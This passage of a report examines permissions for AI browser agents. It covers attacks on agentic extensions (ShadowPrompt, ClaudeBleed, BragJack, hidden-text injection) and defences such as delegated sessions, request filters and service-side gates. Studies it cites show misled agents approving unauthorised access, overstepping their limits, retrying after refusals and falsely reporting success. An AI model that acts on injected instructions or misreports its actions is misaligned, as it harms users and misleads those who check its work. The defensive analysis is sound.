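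The narrowest grant, `activeTab`, doesn't name any sites. According to Google's *The activeTab permission*, an extension gets access to the current tab when the user clicks the extension's button, and loses it when the tab closes or moves to a different origin. In Google's example, an extension keeps its access when the user goes from `https://example.com` to another page there, but loses it if the user goes to `https://chromium.org`. Chrome shows no installation warning for `activeTab`.

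### Why declared permissions were not enough

Chrome's extension system grew out of research on Firefox, whose extensions then ran with all the user's rights on the computer and could read files and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt and others, 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full rights. However, 76% used unnecessarily powerful programming interfaces, which made those rights hard to reduce. Google adopted the paper's proposal to give each extension only the access it declares.

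This helped only when developers declared narrow access. If a developer asked for access to every website, the user had to accept that or do without the extension. Until 2018, a user who objected to an installed extension's access to all sites could only remove it, as gHacks' *Chrome 70 features option to restrict extension access* (2018) explained. That year, Google acknowledged that site permissions had led to "a broad range of misuse - both malicious and unintentional".

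Chrome 70, released that October, let users restrict an extension to chosen sites or require a click before it could access the current page. Users could now give an extension less access than its developer had requested, but the developer's choice stayed in place unless they found the setting and changed it.

Google said in 2020 that a future version of Chrome would stop granting extensions access to their requested sites by default at installation. Vincent (2023), a former member of Google's extensions team, asked in *Default host permission grants during installation* what had happened to that plan. Vincent had noticed that Google's latest mock-ups all seemed to have "On all sites" selected. Google's Oliver Dunk replied that the team was still working through the details and had no specific answer.

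In the same discussion, the developer Uladzimir Yankovich objected that people can't make an informed choice about an extension they have never used. Vincent thought this was a reason to withhold access at first. People could try the extension on a few unimportant sites and grant it more access as they came to trust it. It would also be sensible to start this way with an agent, for example by using it at the paper shop for a month before giving it access to the mailbox.

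Installation warnings can also be confusing. Another developer in the discussion, Cuyler Stuwe, complained that Chrome describes the `tabs` permission as access to browsing history, although most people don't think of their open tabs as history.

Felt, Ha and colleagues studied similar warnings on phones in *Android Permissions* (2012), when Android also listed an app's permissions before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The study shows that people can click through a permission screen without knowing what they have allowed, but it is old and covers a different product, so it doesn't show how many Chrome users understand Chrome's warnings today.

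Android later had apps request its most dangerous permissions when they needed them, a change Yankovich thought had worked well. Agents that ask before opening each new site follow the same approach, but they have to ask far more often than a camera app, which needs permission only once.

### One-click access for an agent

A grant like `activeTab` would suit a request to summarise a page. In the attack Brave demonstrated, it would have kept Comet on Reddit, as an allowlist would, but the user wouldn't have needed to set up a list.

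The printer-paper order could also work this way. The user would open the shop and click the agent's button, and the agent would find the last order and add the paper to the basket. If the checkout were on a different origin, such as `https://checkout.shop.example`, the agent would lose access and the user would have to click again. This is a small inconvenience, and it comes at a useful moment, just before payment. If the agent were comparing many shops, clicking the button at each one would be as tiresome as answering a prompt for each site.

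The method also depends on a person making the click. A flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude's extension let other software forge the clicks that started a task. A permission warning also offers little protection if the agent makes the decision meant for the user. Microsoft found that agentic browsers had downloaded malicious extensions posing as AI tools without the user's explicit approval. The extensions' names and descriptions were evidently convincing enough to mislead the agent.

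### Reviewing code and reviewing an agent

Site permissions are coarse for extensions too. Access to `https://shop.example` covers both the order history and the address book. But Paper Reorder's code would repeat the last order when the user pressed its button, and a reviewer could confirm that it never opened the address book.

Google made this kind of review easier in 2018 by banning obfuscated code, which developers have deliberately made hard to read. More than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions that Google was blocking contained such code. Google also introduced extra reviews for extensions with powerful permissions and told developers to put all their code in the package they submitted.

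A review of a browser extension covers only the version reviewed. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes a group called ShadyPanda that spent seven years publishing legitimate extensions and gaining users' trust before sending out malicious updates. If an update uses only the sites the user has already allowed, Chrome would have no new permission to warn about. A reviewer can still compare the new code with the old.

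The same review reveals much less about an agent. The reviewer might find a function that clicks whatever the model selects, but can't tell from the code whether the model will select "Buy again" or "Delete address". That depends on the user's request, the text on the page and the model, which the vendor can replace on its own servers without updating the extension.

In an attack shown at the Black Hat conference in August, one request to summarise an inbox led Claude to leak the user's Gmail and share their Google Drive, according to *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026). The attacker also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attacker's instructions came from an email, so a reviewer could have read all of the extension's code and found nothing malicious.

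An ordinary extension's code usually limits it to far less than its permissions allow. An agent might use any access it has, so giving it access to every website is riskier than giving an ad blocker the same access. Borah, who works for a company that sells security products for agents, calls the permissions granted at the start "the ceiling on the damage".

### When the agent is an extension

Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT's Chrome extension have two layers of permissions. Chrome grants the first when the user installs the extension, and the vendor's software then applies its own rules about which sites the agent can use.

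Chrome lets users limit an extension to chosen sites. The browser enforces this limit, so the setting could provide a second barrier. A user could restrict the agent's extension to the paper shop, and Chrome would then block its ordinary access to webmail even if the vendor's own check failed.

One exception is that Chrome lets an extension operate the browser through its debugging interface without permission for individual sites. An agent that clicks and types through this interface may be able to use sites the user left off Chrome's allowed list. The user could test this by asking the agent to read a harmless site that isn't on the list.

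An agent that runs as an extension can also have powers its everyday tasks rarely need. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn about Claude's ability to run scripts inside pages. Borah points to another tool that reads the browser's network requests, which can contain session identifiers and access tokens. An attacker who controlled the agent might be able to collect these identifiers and tokens.

### ShadowPrompt: trusting every address under a domain

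In 2026, researchers disclosed three ways for other software to give an agent commands as though they came from the user.

The first, ShadowPrompt, affected Claude in Chrome when it had more than three million users. The extension accepted tasks from any address under `claude.ai`, and one of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA from an outside company, Arkose Labs. A flaw in an old version of the CAPTCHA that was still online let any website the user visited send Claude a task without a click or a permission prompt. Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt* demonstrates a malicious page gaining lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

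Koi Security reported the problem on December 26, 2025. Three weeks later, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted tasks only from the exact origin `https://claude.ai`. Arkose Labs fixed its CAPTCHA in February, which protected people who still had an old version. Koi Security then retested both fixes and found the problem resolved.

### ClaudeBleed: trusting every script on a page

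The second attack, ClaudeBleed, exploited the flaw reported by LayerX and made Claude share a Google Drive file. Anthropic had added an exact origin check after ShadowPrompt, but it did not prevent ClaudeBleed because the malicious script ran on the `claude.ai` page itself. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describes the mistake as trusting where a command came from without considering what was running it.

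LayerX's extension had no special permissions, which is possible because developers can list scripts for particular sites separately from permissions in Chrome. Chrome can also warn users about those sites, but a user would not have learned from a warning about `claude.ai` that the extension could reach their Drive files through Claude.

Anthropic's first fix failed within hours. In mid-July, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reported that Claude's extension still could not reliably tell a user's request from a malicious script's. Borah wrote in early September that the ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed vulnerabilities had both been fixed.

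### BragJack: taking over the vendor's page

Less than two weeks later, The Hacker News reported on BragJack, a set of attacks that the company Forever Security developed against five products. Each product accepted commands from a trusted web page belonging to its vendor. The researchers' extension took over that page using two common permissions, one for changing web pages and one for changing network traffic.

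| Product | What the extension could do | Status in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | Fixed in January 2026 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, see browsing history | No entry in the public vulnerability database |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | Fixed on July 2, 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | No entry in the public vulnerability database |
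| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | No entry in the public vulnerability database |

The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. All five attacks were demonstrations, and each would work only if the user already had the attacker's extension installed.

Installing an agent in Chrome can give other extensions more power than the user approved, even though their manifests don't change. An extension with permission to change web pages can't normally switch on the camera, but it could through Gemini. ClaudeBleed let an extension with no permission to use Google Drive get a file from it.

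### Whether an agent can safely be an extension

In August 2025, two days before Anthropic announced its pilot, Willison predicted that agentic browser extensions were a concept that was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed support his concern. But building the agent into the browser doesn't solve the problem if the agent still follows instructions from a web page that other software can change. Four of the five products in the BragJack research were built into browsers, and the attack on Chrome's assistant reached the camera and local files, which the attack on Claude's extension did not.

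In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed the same weakness in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to the Claude desktop app. An extension able to control `claude.ai` could use Dispatch to run a program on the user's computer. Weizman argued that a signed-in session doesn't prove the user authorised a command. Anthropic said it would retire Dispatch, but Weizman reported that other Claude features allowed the same attack.

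Running the agent in a separate profile or a cloud browser, away from other extensions, would block the routes that ClaudeBleed and BragJack used. It would not have stopped ShadowPrompt, which needed only a malicious website.

Approvals can help too, as long as other software can't give them. Weizman's test extension clicked the "Allow" buttons automatically because they were on the web page it controlled. Borah says an approval that software can give only logs actions and doesn't control them.

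## How people already share accounts with other people

Unlike site permissions, a website's own server can allow some actions on the site and block others. Some sites already do this for people who share an account. A delegate is someone who uses part of another person's account with the owner's permission, such as an assistant who answers a manager's email.

### Gmail delegation

A manager can add an assistant as a delegate in Gmail's settings. According to Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email*, the manager has to verify their identity first, and the assistant has a week to accept the invitation. The assistant then opens the manager's inbox from their own Google account, without needing the manager's password.

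An assistant with delegated access to a manager's Gmail account can read, send and delete the manager's email, but can't use Chat, change the password or open the Google account's settings. Messages the assistant sends show the assistant's address, though an employer can choose to show only the manager's, as Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account* explains. The manager can't tell from the address what the assistant has read or deleted.

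An assistant with delegate access to a manager's email can still do a lot of harm, because they can open the manager's password-reset links and then delete the emails. Single sign-on is safer, because pressing "Continue with Google" on another site would sign the assistant in with their own account.

The manager ends the arrangement by deleting the delegate in Gmail's settings. Google warns that a delegate can still open the mailbox after the owner's password has expired. If an employer turns delegation off for the whole organisation and later turns it back on, the old delegates regain access immediately.

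### Roles on business pages

Facebook divides access more finely. People manage a business's Page through their own Facebook profiles. Meta's *Pages API* lists separate tasks for publishing posts, sending messages, moderating comments, creating ads and viewing statistics, among others. A business could let a consultant view its statistics but not publish anything.

Posts appear under the business's name, but anyone with permission to view the statistics can also see which administrator published a post or comment. If an embarrassing post appears, the business can find out whose access to remove.

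ChatArchitect's *About Page access*, a copy of Meta's help text, says that a person with full control, the broadest role, can delete the Page or remove other people, including others with full control. A shop owner who gives a contractor full control to save time could lose the Page.

LinkedIn has similar roles for company pages. The analyst role mainly gives access to statistics about the page's performance, according to Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn.

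### Cards with spending limits

A cardholder can let someone else spend money by requesting an additional card. At American Express, the additional cardholder has no separate credit account, and the main cardholder must pay for everything charged to the additional card (American Express' *Terms and Conditions*). The additional cardholder can still use the company's app with their own login. Each card has its own number, so the main cardholder can replace a stolen one without replacing the others, according to American Banker's *AmEx Launches New Tools For Cards Added To Primary Charge Accounts*. American Express lists each additional card's charges separately.

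American Express lets the main cardholder limit spending on purchases with an additional card in each billing period, and set a separate limit for cash (*Additional Card Spending Limits Terms & Conditions*). When NerdWallet's *Which Credit Cards Let You Set a Spending Limit for Authorized Users?* compared several major US issuers, only American Express offered limits on all its consumer cards, and these could be as low as $200. Barclays let customers limit only the size of each transaction.

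Suppose a box of printer paper costs $30. A limit of $200 per billing period would allow six boxes. A limit of $100 per transaction would allow three boxes at a time, but the delegate could keep placing orders. Under either limit, the delegate could buy something other than paper.

Spending limits can also have exceptions. In Australia, American Express's limit doesn't apply to cash advances, foreign exchange or loading prepaid cards, which are transactions a thief might try.

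### Brokers and household shopping

Brokers commonly let a customer give someone view-only access, which might suit an accountant, or limited trading authority, which might suit an investment adviser. An adviser with limited authority can buy and sell investments but can't withdraw the customer's money. The adviser usually signs in with their own login, and their trades appear in the customer's records. The authority lasts until the customer cancels it.

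A ban on withdrawals doesn't prevent losses from bad trades. It may not even prevent theft, because an attacker could trick the adviser into buying a worthless share that the attacker wanted to sell.

People in a household can often share payments or benefits without having access to each other's accounts. Amazon lets two adults link their accounts to share delivery benefits, but each keeps a separate login and order history. So one partner couldn't use this feature to look up which paper the other ordered last time.

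With Apple's Ask to Buy, a child chooses an app using their own account, and a parent approves or refuses the purchase on the parent's device. Weizman's test extension clicked "Allow" buttons itself, but malicious software on the child's device can't press the button on the parent's. With some business suppliers, an employee fills the basket and a manager approves the order. If the office-supplies shop offered this, the user could give the agent an employee's login and keep the manager's.

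| Feature | Delegate signs in with | Can do | Can't do | Record | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail delegation | Their own Google account | Read, send and delete mail | Change the password or account settings | Their address on sent mail, unless an employer hides it | The owner removes them |
| Facebook Page, partial access | Their own Facebook profile | Chosen tasks, such as posting or creating ads | Manage other people's access or delete the Page | The team can see who published each post | Someone with full control removes them |
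| American Express additional card | Their own app login | Spend on the main cardholder's account | Exceed any limit on purchases | Charges listed by card | The main cardholder cancels the card |
| Broker's limited trading authority | Usually their own login | Buy and sell investments | Withdraw money | Trades in the owner's records | The owner cancels the authority |
| Apple's Ask to Buy | Their own Apple account | Request a purchase | Complete it without approval | Receipt sent to the adult who pays | That adult stops sharing purchases |

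### Why people still share passwords

Many people share a password even when the website lets them add a delegate, and one likely reason is that sharing a password is easier. Texting someone a Gmail password takes seconds, but a new delegate may wait up to 24 hours for access. The delegate also loses some features, including spelling checks and Google's AI assistant, Gemini in Gmail. Google is only now bringing delegated mailboxes to its phone app.

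*Normal and Easy*, a survey by Song, Faklaris and colleagues, found that sharing accounts with coworkers was a norm, not just a way around a technical obstacle. People wanted to keep joint work in one place, but they had trouble tracking who had done what and controlling who still had access. Separate logins are meant to solve both problems. The survey's 288 responses came from two online recruitment services (Faklaris 2021, *Account sharing sheds light on social cybersecurity*), so they don't show how common sharing is in all workplaces.

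At home, couples may share passwords as a sign of trust, and an older person may need a relative's help to use a bank or health service. Limiting the partner's or relative's access can feel unnecessary or even insulting.

A shared password can also expose accounts that the owner never meant to share. In *Understanding How People Share Passwords*, Moh, Yang and colleagues surveyed 300 people chosen to resemble the US population. Almost a third had used the password from a personal account, or a variant of it, for a shared account. Someone given the password for a family's streaming service might therefore be able to guess the owner's email password.

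Using an agent in a signed-in browser takes even less effort than sharing a password, because the user doesn't have to send anything. Many users will probably choose it even if a shop offers a safer login for agents, unless that login is almost as easy to set up. The users who wanted all their Grok Bot agents to share one Google login also wanted to save effort.

### How open banking reduced password sharing

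Banking is an example of an industry that has started to replace shared passwords. Many budgeting apps that display accounts from several banks used to rely on screen scraping, in which the customer gave the app their bank username and password. The app then signed in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the bank's web pages.

An app that had a customer's bank password could do anything in the account that didn't require a further check, even if it only needed to read balances. The bank might not be able to tell the app from the customer. To stop one app, the customer had to change the password, which also cut off every other app that used it. A signed-in browser agent has similarly broad access.

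In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive took effect in January 2018 and gave licensed companies the right to read a customer's payment accounts or start payments if the customer agreed. Detailed security rules followed in September 2019. The two services require separate permissions, so a company authorised only to read accounts can't make payments. A company has to identify itself to the bank, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets software request specific data or actions. The customer typically approves the connection on the bank's own page or app, without giving the company the password.

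Britain adopted these rules while it was still in the European Union, and its competition authority also ordered nine large banks to build APIs to a common standard.

The rules did not end screen scraping completely. They cover payment accounts but leave out many savings, investment and pension accounts. If a bank's API fails, the European rules can also let a company use the bank's ordinary website, but the company still has to identify itself.

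### The dispute in the United States

The United States has a law on sharing financial data but no settled rules for carrying it out. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* explains that section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act lets consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives" request financial data. It is unclear whether "agents" could include AI agents.

In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule for banks with at least $850 million in assets. The rule would have required them to share data, including the past 24 months of transactions, with companies the customer had authorised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. The largest banks were due to comply in April 2026.

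The rule generally prohibited banks from charging for this access. Banks sued within hours, objecting in part to the cost of building and running the APIs. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* reports that the Trump administration first asked a judge to strike down the rule. JPMorgan then moved to charge data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks. Financial technology companies complained that the fees could put some of them out of business, and the CFPB decided to rewrite the rule instead of having it struck down. The court suspended the compliance dates on October 29, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*.

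Banks and aggregators have made data-sharing agreements without a federal rule. JPMorgan signed contracts with four aggregators that send more than 95% of the open banking data requests it receives, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out*. The aggregators reportedly negotiated lower prices than JPMorgan first proposed. In April 2026, American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reported that major banks were still making API agreements even though the rule was frozen.

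The CFPB sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review in the summer of 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Such reviews normally finish within 90 days, but the CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. The proposal was expected to let banks charge fees after answering a certain number of requests for free (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Open Banking Regulation in 2026*, 2026). Experts told Berry that either the banks or the financial technology companies may sue over the fees, depending on the details (*CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

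Online shops could face a similar dispute over agents. A shop has to pay to build a limited login for agents, and may want to charge the companies that use it. If the fee is high, those companies have a reason to keep using the customer's ordinary session, which costs them nothing extra. An office-supplies shop is also under less pressure than a bank to offer limited access, because the banking rules don't require it to.

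### What carries over to agents

The most useful parts of these features would also work when the delegate is an AI agent. A separate login, for example, would give the user clear records and an easy way to remove the agent.

Limits that the website enforces would also work with agents. Even if misled, an agent that can only view a Page's statistics couldn't publish a post, and one with a $200 card couldn't spend $2,000. The next step for websites is to build such limits into the agent's session.

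But owners also rely on legal and practical protections that are weaker with an agent. A human assistant who steals from their employer can lose their job, be sued or go to prison, and these risks deter most people. An agent doesn't face these consequences. Its vendor might be responsible for some losses, but Google places the responsibility on the user, and the law on agents is still developing. Open banking partly addresses this by requiring the company that runs the software to hold a licence.

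Agents also work faster than people. American Express can send the main cardholder an alert when spending on an additional card approaches its limit. A teenager might take a weekend to spend $200, which gives a parent time to read the alert and call them. An agent could place six orders for paper in a few minutes. The limit would still cap the spending, but the alert might arrive too late for the cardholder to stop the orders.

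People are also harder to mislead with hidden text, because they can't see white words on a white background, while an agent that receives the page's text can read them. Most human assistants would have checked with the manager before sending the resignation letter in OpenAI's staged attack. Criminals fool people too, often with fake invoices, but they have to show the person something believable.

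Gmail delegation is therefore a risky model for agents. The manager gives the assistant access to almost the whole mailbox, trusting them not to misuse password-reset links or private messages. A Page role or a card with a low spending limit is a better model because it restricts the damage a badly behaved delegate can do.

### Whether an AI agent can be a delegate

As of December 2026, Google's, Meta's and American Express' help pages for these features don't describe a way to add an AI agent as a delegate. American Express asks for an additional cardholder's date of birth and Social Security or tax number (*Additional Card Members*), neither of which an agent has.

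Facebook users also can't get around the problem by creating a profile for the agent, because Meta's terms, as quoted in CivicPlus' *Facebook Advisory*, allow each person only one account and require them to use their everyday name. Meta does give other companies' software limited access through its API. After Meta reviews an app and the user approves it, the app receives a token for a particular Page. The token's limits don't apply to a browser agent working in the person's own session.

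Gmail's delegation feature may offer a partial workaround. The user could create a second Google account, add it as a delegate and sign the agent's separate browser profile in to that account only. The agent's address would then appear on the emails it sent, and the user could remove its access without changing their own password. Google describes a delegate as "someone" but doesn't say whether the account may belong to software. The agent could still read every password reset link, so delegation would suit a mailbox used only for orders and bookings better than the user's main one.

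## Proposals for sessions that carry only part of an account's rights

A website could issue an agent a delegated session, which carries only some of the user's rights and which the user can end separately. A shop, for example, could give the agent enough rights to order paper and little else. Facebook's Page roles already limit people in a similar way. An agent's session could be narrower still, because it has to last for only one task.

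### A delegated session for the printer paper

An ordinary session record connects an identifier to an account. A delegated session also has to name the agent, the site, the permitted actions, the limits on the values in those actions and an expiry time, and it needs a way for the user to revoke it. For the paper order, the shop might store this record:

```
{
  "user": "customer-4821",
  "agent": "paper-agent",
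  "site": "https://shop.example",
  "actions": ["view_orders", "edit_basket", "place_order"],
  "limits": {
    "max_total_usd": 50,
    "max_orders": 1,
    "delivery_address": "saved-office",
    "payment_card": "saved-card"
  },
  "expires": "2026-12-05T10:30:00Z",
  "revoked": false
}
```

The agent's browser receives a cookie that points to this record, while the user's cookie still points to the ordinary one. When a request arrives with the agent's cookie, the server checks that the session is still valid, looks for the action on the list and compares the request's values with the limits. The table shows how the server would handle three requests if the agent had not yet bought anything.

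| Request | Is the action on the list? | Are the values within the limits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order one box of paper for $30, sent to the office | Yes | Yes | The shop places the order |
| Order ten boxes for $300, sent to the office | Yes | No, the limit is $50 | The shop refuses |
| Change the saved delivery address | No | The shop doesn't need to check | The shop refuses |

The shop would refuse the $300 order whether the agent had misread the quantity or followed a malicious review. After the $30 purchase, it would also refuse a second order, because the session allows only one. Without that rule, the agent could spend any amount through repeated $50 orders.

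The record doesn't include "the same paper as last time", which is hard to turn into a rule, so the agent could still buy a $45 stapler. The user could add a product number to the limits, but then the agent couldn't choose a substitute if the paper was out of stock.

Placing the order also creates a new resource, the order itself, but this session gives the agent no right to cancel it or return the paper. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats access to such a resource as a separate decision, even when the user authorised the action that created it.

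Other proposals have similar fields. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) add that the agent should act as the user's representative, not as a new owner of the account. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a token that would extend a person's paid subscription to their agent. The token would record the subscription, the agent and the permitted uses, and would allow the access to expire or be revoked.

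OAuth can partly limit what an agent does in an account. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth scopes specify a kind of operation but not its values, so a scope for placing orders would cover both a $30 order and a $300 one. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can carry more detailed terms, which could include a price and an address, but the shop would still have to write the code that checks them.

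Software for building agents often has the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, check the values in each call. For example, an agent allowed to use a "buy" tool could pay any price.

### A filter in the browser

Software on the user's computer can apply limits without changing the shop's server. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that inspects each request before the browser sends it. The extension checks requests because clicks are hard to interpret. A click at the same point might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking particular ways of navigating doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked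 the result.

The site's list of what its requests do, which ceLLMate calls an agent sitemap, might say that a request to a certain Amazon address places an order. With such a list, the paper order would go through these steps:

1. The user asks for the same paper as last time from `shop.example`, for no more than $50.
2. A language model chooses suitable rules from a prepared set and fills in the $50 limit. It sees the user's request but no web pages, so a malicious review can't influence its choice.
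3. The user checks the rules and approves them.
4. The agent presses the final button, and the extension finds the resulting request in the shop's sitemap.
5. The extension compares the total with $50 and either sends the request or blocks it.

The last step can be difficult. Amazon's order request, for example, doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page beforehand. If the agent changes the quantity and orders immediately, the extension may use an old total. Meng and colleagues reduced this risk by slowing the agent down. They also added an optional counter, since an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise buy two $49 baskets in separate orders.

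Three models chose the right rules at least 94% of the time in each category of a 209-task test. They did worse on the 32 shopping tasks where they also had to fill in values such as a price or quantity, getting everything right between 81% and 97% of the time. These errors make the user's check in the third step important, because the filter can't enforce a price limit that is missing.

To test the filter itself, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that acted like an agent fully controlled by an attacker. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or let outsiders into an account on GitLab, a site for software projects. The extension blocked all 12, but every attack needed an action outside the rules, which allowed only reading and writing project issues. The extension would have let the agent post a malicious comment, because the task required commenting.

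A filter depends on the accuracy of its sitemap. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap by hand that covers 51 GitLab actions. They expect websites to publish their own, though volunteers could also maintain them, as volunteers do with the lists that ad blockers use. If the paper shop moved its checkout to a new address and nobody updated the sitemap, the price limit could stop working.

The prototype also assumes that no malicious extension interferes with requests, and the attacks on Claude's extension show that this assumption can fail. It does not cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. The cookie behind the filter still has the account's full rights, so an attacker who copied it to another browser would escape the limits.

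### Limits enforced by the website

A website can enforce limits more reliably because every request must go through its server. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a demonstration site with a separate login for agents. The user decides which personal details each agent may read and gives that agent a high, medium or low level of trust.

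The login uses a separate service that issues temporary keys:

1. The user asks the service for a key for one of their agents and passes the key's ID to that agent.
2. The agent collects the key. The service refuses if the agent has the wrong trust level or has already collected it.
3. The website shows the agent a new random number.
4. The agent combines the number with its key to calculate a code, then sends the code and the key's ID to the website.
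5. The website gets the key from the service and makes the same calculation. If the codes match, it signs the agent in.

The agent proves it has the key without sending the key to the website, and it never needs the user's password. In the example settings, sign-in lasts two hours for a highly trusted agent, one hour for an agent with medium trust and five minutes for an agent with low trust. The site rejects any request for details the user hasn't shared with that agent.

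In the tests, a low-trust agent could read the user's email address but not their phone number, and the site ended each session on time. Every check worked in all five trials for each condition. These results show that the design runs, but the researchers had not formally verified it or tried it with real customers. The whole system ran on one machine, and the agent took more than two minutes on average to sign in and retrieve the permitted details.

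The site's limits cover personal details and time, so it would need further rules to stop the $300 order. The purchase was also simulated, and the agent retrieved the user's card information to complete it. A real shop could protect the customer better by charging the saved card without showing the agent its number. Otherwise, a misled agent could give the number to a thief, who could use it after the session expired.

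### A proxy that holds the real credentials

A third option is to keep the user's real credentials in a proxy, a program that passes requests between the agent and the website. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, designed such a system for agents that use services like Gmail and Slack through their programming interfaces. It works as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform.
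2. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any new ones.
3. The agent receives a temporary token that works only with MiniScope.
4. MiniScope checks each request the agent makes. If the user has granted the necessary permission, it attaches the real credentials and forwards the request.
5. When the session ends, MiniScope discards the permissions the user granted only for that session.

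The second step is an optimisation problem. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope grants permission *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ᵥ be the number of operations that permission allows. MiniScope minimises the total

Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ

while making sure the chosen permissions cover every operation in the plan. Suppose an agent needs to read and send email. If the reading permission allows 12 operations, the sending permission allows 4 and full access allows 79, MiniScope chooses the first two, for a total of 16.

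Zhu and colleagues used the same calculation to check the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to other services in 2025. Six of these connections had more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, could perform 50 operations when its advertised features required only 32. The extra access let it change and delete emails, although ChatGPT presented the connection as read-only.

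MiniScope can catch an attack that needs a new permission. If a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, MiniScope prompts the user for permission to delete messages. But an instruction to send the reply to an attacker would not trigger a prompt, because the agent already has permission to send messages. Prompts could also become tiresome. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how the simulated user answered the prompts.

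Zhu and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to web agents. For the paper shop, the proxy would hold the real session cookie and give the agent a substitute. Like a browser filter, the proxy would need a list of what each request to the shop does. Device Bound Session Credentials could also cause problems, because a proxy on another computer would have to prove that it held the key to the user's session.

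A task may also involve several agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a new, short-lived token each time one agent passes part of a task to another. The new token has fewer rights and works only for the agent that receives it. However, each service has to trust the broker. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no production-ready standard lets every service trace a chain of these handoffs back to the person who started it.

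| Where the limit applies | What the website has to build | Which requests it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the browser | Nothing, if someone else describes its requests | Those from that browser | The description can be wrong, and the cookie keeps its full rights |
| Website | Agent sessions and checks on each action | All those made with the agent's session | The website may never build it |
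| Proxy | Nothing, if someone else describes its requests | Those sent through the proxy | The proxy's operator may hold live sessions for many people |

The paper shop's website is the best place to enforce the price limit, because the shop calculates the total and knows the saved address. A browser filter or proxy is a useful substitute until shops offer sessions with limited rights.

### "The Agent Clicks Approve"

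Hossen's October 2026 study, *The Agent Clicks Approve*, provides the clearest evidence for a check at the service. Without a defence, agents misled by a note on a page completed all 73 unauthorised actions, approving an outside application 53 times and registering an address for billing events 20 times.

The approval page displayed a code containing the word "privileged", and some versions asked the reader to review the request first, but neither detail stopped the agent. When Hossen replaced the malicious note with a harmless one, no agent tried to grant access in any of 92 runs.

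Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that it should not trust page text, but seven of 10 approval attacks still succeeded. When the pages labelled the note as untrusted and used standard terms such as "OAuth consent", one of 10 succeeded. Real attackers are unlikely to label their instructions as untrusted, so tests on clearly marked pages can make a model look safer than it is.

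The more effective defence was a check Hossen calls an authority envelope gate. An envelope is the set of approvals or addresses that the user's task permits, and the service fixes it before the agent opens any page. For an approval, the envelope names the application and the account, but it is empty if the user only wants a page summarised. The gate compares each request with the envelope and rejects any that doesn't match.

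The gate stopped all 70 attacks and allowed the action in all 73 authorised control runs. The misled agents sent 103 requests because some retried after a refusal.

The envelope has to be specific enough to identify the account. In one control, the user authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected each attempt. A gate that checked only the application's name would have allowed them. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and submitted nothing in eight runs.

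Blocking the agent did not fully end the attack. In 49 of the 53 approval runs with the gate, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step for the user. A user who trusted the report might then press the button, and the service would receive a genuine request from the account holder. In two other runs, the agent wrongly reported that the access had been approved. The service should therefore tell the user directly what it blocked and why.

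These results come from a synthetic site that did not require a second factor. The main experiment used two models, one agent framework and one malicious note per scenario. Other wordings and models gave different results. With a less direct note, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs.

Any correctly written gate would have produced the zero out of 70, because the attack tasks permitted no approvals or new addresses and the gated page was the only way to perform the action. The more informative findings are that the agents kept trying and that the gate didn't block authorised work in the control runs.

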